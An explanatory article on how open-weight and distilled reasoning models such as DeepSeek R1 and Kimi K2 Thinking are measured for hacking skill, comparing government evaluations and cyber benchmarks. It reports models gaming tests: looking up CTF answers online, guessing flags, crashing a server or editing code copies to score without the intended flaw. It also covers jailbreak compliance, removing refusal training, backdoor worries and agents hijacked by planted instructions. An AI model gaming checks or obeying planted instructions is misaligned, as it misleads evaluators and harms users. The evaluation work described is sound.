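# Offensive cyber capability of open-weight and distilled reasoning models

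## Open weights, reasoning training and how hacking skill is measured

The behaviour of a large language model depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change the model. The best-known recent examples come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI.

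Offensive cyber capability means skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. Security professionals need it to test defences, and criminals and spies need it too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the most capable models have consistently been closed, with open-weight models trailing by some months. The institute treats that delay as time for defenders to repair software with the strongest closed models, before similar skill becomes available to people whom no developer is watching. Estimates of the delay rest on tests of hacking skill, whose results depend a good deal on choices the tester makes.

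### What publication takes away

Developers can build safeguards against misuse into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests. They can also add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. These outer controls work only when requests pass through computers the developer runs. Once someone runs a copy of the weights elsewhere, the developer cannot see the requests sent to it or ban its users. The developer also cannot fix weaknesses discovered later in that copy, or withdraw it. AISI stresses that this loss of control is permanent, because people can keep copying and redistributing the files.

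An open-weight model keeps its refusal training when it is released, but that training offers little protection against a determined user. Further training can undo it, often easily, and so can editing the model directly, a method known as abliteration. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore treats its refusal tests, which used only prompts, as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

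Open weights let a hospital or a bank run a model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on a version that no vendor can alter or discontinue. Attackers get the same benefits. Open weights also let researchers study the model's internals, which some safety work requires. Other companies can train the model further or use its answers to train a smaller model, a practice called distillation.

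### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text, and all training after that is called post-training. Since late 2024, the most important part of post-training has been the training that produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer or act. The main method is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

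The developer collects such tasks and has the model attempt each one several times, writing out its steps. The checking program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the text of successful attempts more probable and the text of failed ones less probable. One common version subtracts the average reward for all attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward. If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 in the update and each failure as −0.25 (many implementations also rescale these numbers by their spread).

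Habits such as checking an intermediate result or abandoning a dead end become more frequent because they turn up more often in successful attempts, so nobody has to show the model how to reason well. If all 16 attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need tasks near the limit of what the model can already do.

Hacking suits this kind of training unusually well because software can check whether the model has retrieved a secret string from a protected system or crashed a program, so no human has to grade the work, as someone would with an essay. This feedback also helps the model after training, since it can try an attack, read the error message and try again. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI found that extra computation helps most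 where a model can verify its own work, for instance by testing an exploit (a program or input that turns a flaw into something an attacker can use).

Reasoning helps some models more than others. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two closed models on *CyberGym*, a test using real software flaws, with "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking raised the share of tasks OpenAI's GPT-5 solved from 7.7% to 22.0%, but improved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly. Models specially trained for ordinary software repair solved 2% or less, so skill at fixing programs did not automatically carry over to breaking them.

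### The two government evaluators

CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce. Its UK counterpart, AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, before its release, with cyber capability as one of three subjects. In July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from Moonshot AI. CAISI also runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that AISI developed.

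CAISI reaches closed models through cloud services, but for its GLM-5.2 assessment it downloaded the open weights and ran them on servers it controlled. This gives it a copy that nobody can change without its knowledge, but a faulty set-up could make the model look worse than it is. To reduce this risk, CAISI first reproduced some of the developer's published results. According to its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also commits to its list of benchmarks in advance. Developers, by contrast, choose which benchmarks to report and have an incentive to choose flattering ones. CAISI then places all models on a single scale using item response theory, a technique from educational testing.

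### Capture-the-flag challenges

A model can know a lot about security and still be bad at attacking systems. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that leading models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20 to 40% in exercises where they had to attack rival systems while defending their own. Evaluators therefore connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer, feeds back the output and lets it continue. They then check what the model achieved.

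Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are hacking competition tasks in which the competitor breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), exploitation and a miscellaneous category. *Cybench* measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The main score counts only complete solutions, but *Cybench* also splits each challenge into subtasks for partial credit. Without the subtasks to guide it, no model in 2024 could solve a challenge that had taken humans longer than 11 minutes.

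Many Cybench challenges now have walkthroughs on the open web. When CAISI searched its test logs in 2025, it found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge by looking up the answer, and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. Agents had also found a flag accidentally left in a readable configuration file. CAISI calls this solution contamination. Ordinary contamination happens earlier, when test material gets into a model's training data. Cutting off internet access during the test prevents lookups but does not affect what a model has already memorised.

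CAISI's newer set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, contains 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. A model's score is the percentage it solves. The set has seven times as many challenges as Cybench, so it can separate models of similar strength more reliably. However, the challenges are public, so models may still have seen them in training.

AISI has its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests one skill, such as reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography or vulnerability research. The full suite has 96 tasks. For comparisons with older models AISI uses 70 of them, at four levels of human skill:

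- 18 for a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little security knowledge
- 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten

AISI gives a model five attempts at each task and reports the average success rate. There are only eight expert tasks, so one task going from never solved to always solved raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand to keep lookups and other shortcuts out of the published figures.

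*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, suggests that CTFs are approaching saturation, the point at which the strongest models solve nearly every challenge and the test no longer tells them apart. Open models are further from that point, so CTFs will probably stay informative about them for longer. But comparing an open model with a closed one that has saturated the test will make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

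### Flaws in real software

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests models on web applications that people use, rather than on puzzles. It covers 40 flaws from the US government's public vulnerability database, all published within about six weeks in 2024 and rated at least 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable applications in isolation, and spent between 5 and 24 hours setting up and exploiting each flaw. The model gets the published description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting, but has to find the flaw itself in the "zero-day" setting.

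Success in CVE-Bench means achieving any one of eight goals: making the site unresponsive, reading files, creating a file, reading the database, altering it, logging in as administrator, raising a user's privileges, or making the server send a request that it shouldn't. A grading program on the target checks for these effects but not how the model caused them, so a model can succeed without using the intended flaw. CAISI found several models doing this in an internal version of the benchmark, which mixes public and private tasks. One of them, GPT-4o, sent data to the server until the server stopped responding.

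The developers of CVE-Bench have since closed such loopholes. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving security agents, version 2.0 fixed the validity problems, and version 2.1.0 replaced one of the criteria, arbitrary file upload, with a harder one, running code on the server. A CVE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without a version number. For example, the 90% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 refers to version 1.0.

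CyberGym is far larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Wang and colleagues drew them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. In the main task, the model receives the source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the version of the program from before the flaw was repaired but not the repaired version, so triggering an unrelated bug earns no credit. Other settings range from giving the model only the code to including the repair itself.

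Developers of closed and open models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, report CyberGym scores when they release a model, so the test is useful for comparing their claims. Its scope is narrow, however, because it covers memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and turning an input that crashes a program into one that takes control of it requires much more work.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures that remaining distance. Its targets are 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is about as hard a target as exists in everyday software. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, even if the flaw is already public. All the usual defences stay on, including a sandbox that confines the memory the engine works with. The model gets a description of the flaw and the patch that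 repairs it, so the benchmark covers attacks on users who have not yet updated, but not the discovery of new flaws. Sixteen capability flags, grouped into five tiers, record how far the model gets.

| Tier | Flags | What the model has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 2 | Its input runs the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | Its input makes the vulnerable version fail where the repaired one does not |
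| 3 | 4 | It can read, write or forge objects inside the sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | It can locate, read and write memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 (highest) | 2 | It controls which instruction runs next, and can run code of its own |

The grading program plants fresh random secrets for every check and credits a flag only if the submission passes three rounds in a row, so a model can't earn a flag by repeating a number it saw earlier. Lee and Brumley report the number of flaws on which a model reached each tier, while CAISI reports the percentage of all available flags. Tiers 5 and 4 together hold 5 of the 16 flags. If all 16 applied to every flaw, a model that collected those five each time and no others would score 31% without producing a working exploit. The number of flaws on which a model managed to run its own code (arbitrary code execution) is therefore a better measure of danger than the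 percentage.

### A whole network

An intruder in a company network has to carry out many such steps in sequence. To test this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (simulated network) that represents a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The usual score is the average number of steps completed over ten runs, but AISI also counts full takeovers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to achieve one, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

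The network is an easy target. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The attack starts inside the network, and UK AISI and CAISI add that the designers deliberately included a path to the goal. A takeover therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a foothold, but does not show whether it could beat a well-defended one. Both RAND and AISI want tests with active defenders.

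Step counts are also hard to interpret because the steps come in sequence. A model that gets stuck on one step isn't tested on the later ones, and it may have stalled because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. On "Cooling Tower", another AISI range, which involves industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial systems. When AISI compares open and closed models, it treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

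### Why the same model gets different scores

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, budget or further training. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that results in their attack-and-defence exercises differed by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the scaffold matched the model. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a richer terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better but GPT-4o did worse.

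Lee and Brumley found the same with coaching, in which the test software reminds the model to submit its work or tells it to keep going. Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures cut more runs short. Lee and Brumley therefore treat the uncoached results as primary. CAISI runs ExploitBench with the reminders switched on, so its figures differ from theirs in the use of reminders as well as in how flags are counted. Using one scaffold for all models makes them easier to compare, but it does not show the best each can do.

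The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 20% of tries therefore has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. AISI's narrow-task score is an average, so it would be 20% for this model, whereas Lee and Brumley credit a model with anything it achieved in any of three runs. Which method is more realistic depends on the attack. Someone working on a private copy of a browser can fail a hundred times and pay only for the computing, while failures inside a live network may alert its owners.

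Measured hacking skill also depends on how much text a model may process. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and testers usually cap the number a run may use. AISI found that each doubling of this budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. Its 70-task comparison allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and raising that to 50 million would take a little over four doublings. Even 50 million may be too few to show a model's full ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten closed models up to 50 million tokens on 71 CTF challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit.

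McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models score higher at large token budgets, where they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. If the strongest closed models make better use of extra tokens, a small budget will understate their lead over open models. AISI checked for this by repeating its narrow-task comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. The two open models in that comparison still matched the same closed models as before, which suggests that the original budget had not understated the closed models' lead over those two.

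Token budgets are hard to compare even when they look alike, because evaluators count tokens differently. An agent rereads the conversation before each step, so the total input grows very quickly although little of it is new. To account for this, CAISI counts output tokens at 100%, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens, including those reread, at 2%.

Suppose a run outputs 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 tokens of distinct material, and rereading brings the total input to 20 million. The weighted sum is 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 715,000 tokens, which is within CAISI's limit of 1 million for CTF-Archive-Diamond. A plain count of input plus output gives 20.2 million, eight times the 2.5 million in AISI's comparison. The weights roughly resemble prices. For GPT-5.4 mini, input that a provider has already processed costs under 2% as much as output. Under these weights, a model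 that reasons at length uses up its budget faster than one that mostly reads.

ExploitBench instead limits each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley argue that a spending cap would penalise models with expensive providers, and a time cap would penalise models with slow ones. However, effort still varies enormously under a turn limit. The average run cost $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7, an open-weight model, and $204 with Mythos Preview.

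Safeguards also affect scores, since a task that the model refuses counts as a failure. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested closed models with their outer controls switched off. Ordinary customers get those models with the controls on, so the scores overstate what a member of the public could do with them. The scores for open models understate it, because CAISI left their refusal training in place and tested no versions with it removed. AISI thinks its own set-up also slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to optimise them, whereas anyone with the weights can spend as long as they like doing so.

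## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1. R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights and let users read all of its reasoning, which OpenAI kept private for o1. DeepSeek also published several smaller models distilled from R1.

### Why R1 caused alarm

In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) writes that R1 concerned policymakers because it was capable, efficient and developed in China, and because nobody could control its use after release. Part of the concern was for R1's own users. In testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy researcher Tim Fist warned that the Chinese Communist Party can exert control over Chinese companies, and that a developer could build a backdoor into a model and outsiders would have no good way to detect the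 backdoor.

The other worry was that attackers would use R1, and its refusal training was a weak obstacle. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. There was also some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without reasoning training. R1 could also write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal training, and these worked on R1 and on small models from Google and Meta.

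But a model that agrees to help with an attack is dangerous only if its help is effective, and the early evidence on R1's effectiveness was mixed.

### High marks on questions, low marks on attacks

The most quoted evidence of R1's hacking ability came from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government and maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for testing models on offensive cyber operations and tried it out with three benchmarks. R1 was the first model they found that could correctly answer more than 90% of the questions in one of these, a multiple-choice test called the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs.

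Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that R1 answered every question correctly on a 30-question version of the test covering 44 ATT&CK techniques, while Mixtral 8x22B, an older open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored 60%. On an extended version, R1 scored 91.8% and GPT-4o 85.2%. The test inserts random usernames and network addresses, so a model can't pass just by memorising the wording of questions.

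R1's score looks less dramatic next to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had no reasoning training and had been public since May 2024, yet it scored only 6.6 points lower. Most of the knowledge the test measured was therefore already available to anyone with a chatbot account, though only under OpenAI's monitoring.

The MITRE researchers wrote that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient", according to SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*, because real operations also require perceiving the state of a network and using tools. They therefore also had models act as attackers in a simulated network. In one scenario, according to Cyber Security News, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached its objective in 8 steps while Command R+ took 34, and all the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators. The agent results that Kouremetis and colleagues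 highlight are for the Llama and Mixtral families, but the finding about R1 concerned its knowledge.

CAISI tested R1 as an agent on Cybench, where it solved 16.7% of the 40 challenges, or between six and seven on average. CAISI also ran MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, so R1's knowledge and its performance as an agent can be compared using results from the same evaluator. R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, just 2.3 points below OpenAI's GPT-5, but it was 56.8 points below GPT-5 on Cybench.

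De Gregorio grants that multiple-choice tests have limitations, but argues that users with offensive intent could readily apply the knowledge R1 showed on them. This is plausible for a person who can already operate the tools and needs advice, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether R1 would help that person more than GPT-4o or a search engine would. For an attacker who wants the model to do the work, the Cybench score is the better guide. De Gregorio proposes restricting specific capabilities that tests have demonstrated, such as consistent success at generating exploits for critical flaws, and R1's agent results fell far short of that.

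### Why R1's knowledge did not carry over

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports how 18 models scored on both knowledge tests and Cybench. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, scored 94.6% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice security test, and 25% on Cybench. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored less than 12 points lower on CyberMetric, at 83%, but solved none of Cybench's hacking challenges.

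One thing missing was skill with tools, which even an excellent reasoning model may lack. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 90% on a test of competitive programming but 8.5% on GAIA, a set of tasks that require web browsing, handling files and running code. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, scored only 63% on the programming test but 56% on GAIA, and it solved twice as many Cybench challenges as QwQ-32B. Most early reasoning training used reinforcement learning on problems that a model answers in one go, which gives it little practice at working with a computer.

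Reasoning did help, however. When Shanghai AI Lab turned on thinking mode in Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, the model's Cybench score rose from 5% (two challenges) to 17.5% (seven), while its CyberMetric score barely changed. The model had the same knowledge in both modes but used it better when it could plan.

Longer attacks are harder to complete because their steps depend on one another. Suppose a task takes 15 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single mistake is fatal, the model will finish only about 21% of the time (0.9^15). If it notices each mistake and gets one more try with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it will finish about 86% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model that usually gets each step right can still fail at most long tasks, and how much its success depends on recovering from errors.

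The models of 2025 were often bad at recovering from failed attempts. Shanghai AI Lab describes some runs that used up all their rounds on one approach after another, and others that ended after the model submitted three wrong flags, believing each was correct. Mid-range models such as Llama 3.1 70B were especially prone to this overconfidence, while R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini ran out of rounds on challenges that were too hard for them.

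The lab also concludes that models rarely correct themselves, because 83 of the 90 successful solutions came on the first submission. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because flags usually have a recognisable format, so a model that has found one will normally submit it correctly the first time, however many errors it corrected on the way. The limit of 15 rounds per run may also have cut off runs that would have recovered.

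In CVE-Bench, the model gets a copy of the target's source code to study. CAISI's test logs show that several models, including R1, edited this copy to remove its protections, presumably to weaken the real server, which was on another machine. CAISI found that this never worked. Every model it checked also tried guessing the flag on Cybench at least once, which never worked either. OpenAI's closed models o1 and o4-mini edited the source code most often.

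### CAISI's September evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. DeepSeek had released V3.1 in August, and it can answer with or without extended reasoning. CAISI compared the three with four American models. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were closed, and gpt-oss was an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI had released two days before GPT-5. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance and the rest covered areas such as security and censorship.

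CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The results therefore apply to the models as an attacker could run them privately. In the cyber tests, the scaffold gave each model a command line and Python, and the Cybench agents also had internet access. CAISI capped run length with its weighted token count and used its internal version of CVE-Bench.

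The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. CAISI found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Despite DeepSeek's low prices, one American model, which Ticong identifies as GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Ticong adds that this comparison included the cost of retries and tool calls. An attacker who pays for computing cares about the cost of a finished task, which can be high even when the price per token is low.

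CAISI also ran security tests, which measured how easily other people could misuse or hijack the models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This vulnerability to hijacking endangers people who deploy a DeepSeek agent, but it is unrelated to how well the model hacks.

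### Kimi K2 Thinking and the full table

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI evaluated it that month and published the results alongside its earlier ones on 12 December. The figures below show the percentage of tasks each model solved. All seven models are now old, and CAISI has since switched to a harder set of challenges, so the scores describe the state of the field in 2025.

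| Model | Released | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | open | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | open | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | open | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | open | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | open | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | closed | 46.9 | 66.7 |
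| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 73.5 | 65.6 |

R1's Cybench score more than doubled in four months without a larger model. According to Shanghai AI Lab, R1-0528 came from more computing power and better algorithms in post-training, and it also handled tool calls better. That fits the explanation above, because better tool use should help far more on Cybench than on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU-Pro, where R1-0528 gained only 1.5 points over R1. Because the improvement was so fast and other people can also continue an open model's post-training, a weak agent score at release offers little reassurance.

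After May, the Chinese models improved more slowly on Cybench. V3.1 scored 4.5 points higher than R1-0528, a difference of about two challenges, and K2 Thinking did not improve on V3.1. On CVE-Bench, scores barely changed from R1-0528 to V3.1, then rose 13.8 points with K2 Thinking.

This explains how CAISI could call K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, while also saying that the model's capabilities had improved on the previous open-weight frontier. In cyber, only the CVE-Bench score supports the claim about the frontier, because gpt-oss had already scored higher than K2 Thinking on Cybench three months earlier.

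The best open model on Cybench was an American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, although public discussion for most of 2025 treated open-weight risk as a question about China. It scored 2.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4, but that is a difference of about one challenge, effectively a tie. The scores are for gpt-oss as OpenAI published it, without further training by others.

Gpt-oss was also popular, with more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own. K2 Thinking had less than 5% of gpt-oss's downloads at the same age, and 10% of R1's. Downloads are an imperfect measure of reach, since one company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, but K2 Thinking clearly spread less widely than its rank as the top Chinese model might suggest.

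### Two benchmarks, two rankings

The table shows that how far open models trailed closed ones in 2025 depended on the benchmark. The best closed model led the best open one by 24 points on Cybench and by 16 on CVE-Bench. The order of individual models also changed. Opus 4 was almost 27 points behind GPT-5 on Cybench but marginally ahead of it on CVE-Bench, and gpt-oss and K2 Thinking also ranked in the opposite order on the two benchmarks.

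The difference probably comes from the kind of work each benchmark tests. Cybench contains many puzzles, including cryptography, that reward mathematical reasoning, while CVE-Bench requires navigating an existing web application. CAISI's software engineering results support this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source programs, Opus 4 came first, GPT-5 second and K2 Thinking third, as on CVE-Bench. Gpt-oss scored only 42.6%, compared with K2 Thinking's 56.2%. With only seven models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

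Small differences in the table mean little. CAISI checked 15 CVE-Bench tasks when it searched its logs for cheating. If the scores in the table come from the same 15 tasks, each task counts for 6.7 points, and the 8.3-point gap between K2 Thinking and gpt-oss is little more than one task.

Cheating also adds some noise. CAISI found that at least 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs, including some from Opus 4, contained a success that did not use the intended flaw. On Cybench the figure was 0.3%, and CAISI found no lookups by R1 or R1-0528. Even if GPT-5's three lookups all came from a single pass through the 40 challenges, removing them would lower its score by only 7.5 points, to 66%, still far ahead of every open model.

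The choice of evaluator can affect a score more than the choice of model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model from Meta, gives gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, a Cybench score of 27.5%, while CAISI reported 49.5% for gpt-oss. Meta's figure was lower even though its testers counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so something else, such as the tools or the budget, must explain the gap. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b solved only one more challenge than either Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder or Meta's own model.

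R1-0528 also scored higher in CAISI's evaluation (35.5%) than in Shanghai AI Lab's (25%), where it solved one more challenge than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. That near-tie is weak evidence that R1-0528 had caught up, because a limit of 15 rounds per run gives a stronger agent little opportunity to pull ahead. CAISI's figures are best used to compare models within its own table.

### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

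Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, presented CAISI's September evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". CAISI ran the evaluation under an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models. Lutnick's description fits the cyber results well enough, but not the MMLU-Pro results, where DeepSeek V3.1 was about one point behind the best American model.

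The developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay in which he discloses that he makes uncensored versions of AI models. He argues that CAISI confused the risks of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with those of running its weights locally, where no data leaves the machine, and that it produced no evidence of backdoors or spying. This is a fair objection to how officials presented the evaluation, but it does not affect the hacking scores, which came from local copies. If Fist is right that nobody has a good way to detect backdoors, the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

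Hartford also objects that CAISI left Llama, Mistral and Falcon out of the comparison. He argues that including them would have shown that weak safeguards are typical of open models. He overlooks that CAISI did include gpt-oss, although he says elsewhere in the essay that it is very easy to jailbreak.

Neither side emphasised that including the missing models in the comparison of hacking skill would have made DeepSeek look better as a developer, while also showing that its models were a clear improvement for anyone looking for a free hacking tool. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, R1-0528 solved 25% of Cybench, compared with between 0% and 7.5% for the Llama models and 5% for Mistral Small 3.1.

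Hartford also complains that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. That is true of CAISI's CVE-Bench, but private tasks reduce the risk of contamination, and two months later CAISI published the loopholes it had found in this benchmark. Cybench, where the gap was larger, is public. CAISI's Cybench score for R1-0528 was also 10.5 points higher than the one from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese institute, which suggests that CAISI's set-up did not put DeepSeek at a disadvantage.

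Hartford's strongest point concerns older American models. He asks how GPT-3 would have done against jailbreaking in 2020, and the question applies equally to hacking. CAISI compared DeepSeek only with American models from May to August 2025. That comparison gives the gap in percentage points, but defenders need to know how many months they have. Estimating that requires finding the older closed model that the open one has just matched. AISI made that kind of estimate and put the gap at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

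## Distilled, small and retrained models

AISI's estimate of 6 to 10 months concerns the strongest open models, which few people own the hardware to run. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several expensive chips, while a model with 8 billion runs on a good laptop. If a model that small can have hacking skill, far more people can use it in private. The two main ways developers can give a small model this skill are to train it on a stronger model's outputs or to let it practise on tasks that a program can check. Outsiders can use the same methods on a large open model after its release, so tests of the published version may understate what the model can do after further training.

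### How distillation works

The developer collects problems and has the stronger model, the teacher, write solutions, including any reasoning it shows. A filter then removes solutions with a wrong answer or flag. The smaller model, the student, trains on the remaining solutions by learning to predict each token from the text before it.

Call the problem *x* and the tokens of the teacher's solution *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce this loss, summed over every position *t* in the solution:

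L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token given 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 90% adds 0.11. The solution to a hacking exercise alternates between the teacher's commands and the computer's output. Developers usually exclude the output from the loss, because the student only needs to learn to write the commands.

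An older form of distillation trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's text, such as whether two commands were almost equally likely. Customers of a closed model usually receive only the text, so they have to use the simpler method of training the student on it.

Student models easily learn what the solutions show repeatedly, such as the format for calling a tool, the order in which to examine an unfamiliar machine, or the habit of checking a result. Other things transfer less well. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which imitation made a student resemble its teacher in style without closing the gap in ability. They also warn that a student can reach situations its teacher never encountered, where it has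 no example to follow.

The second problem grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of straying from the teacher's path at each step and never recovers. On average, it will spend about 7 steps of a 40-step run off the path, and about 25 steps of an 80-step run. A student that recovered immediately would average less than one step off the path in either case. Real students fall between these extremes. A skilled teacher makes few mistakes, so its solutions give the student few examples of recovery to learn from.

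The teacher's external safeguards do not transfer to the student because they run on the provider's computers. The student will refuse harmful requests only if its own training included refusals.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

Together with R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, these models received no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without distillation on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 73% for the distilled model of the same size.

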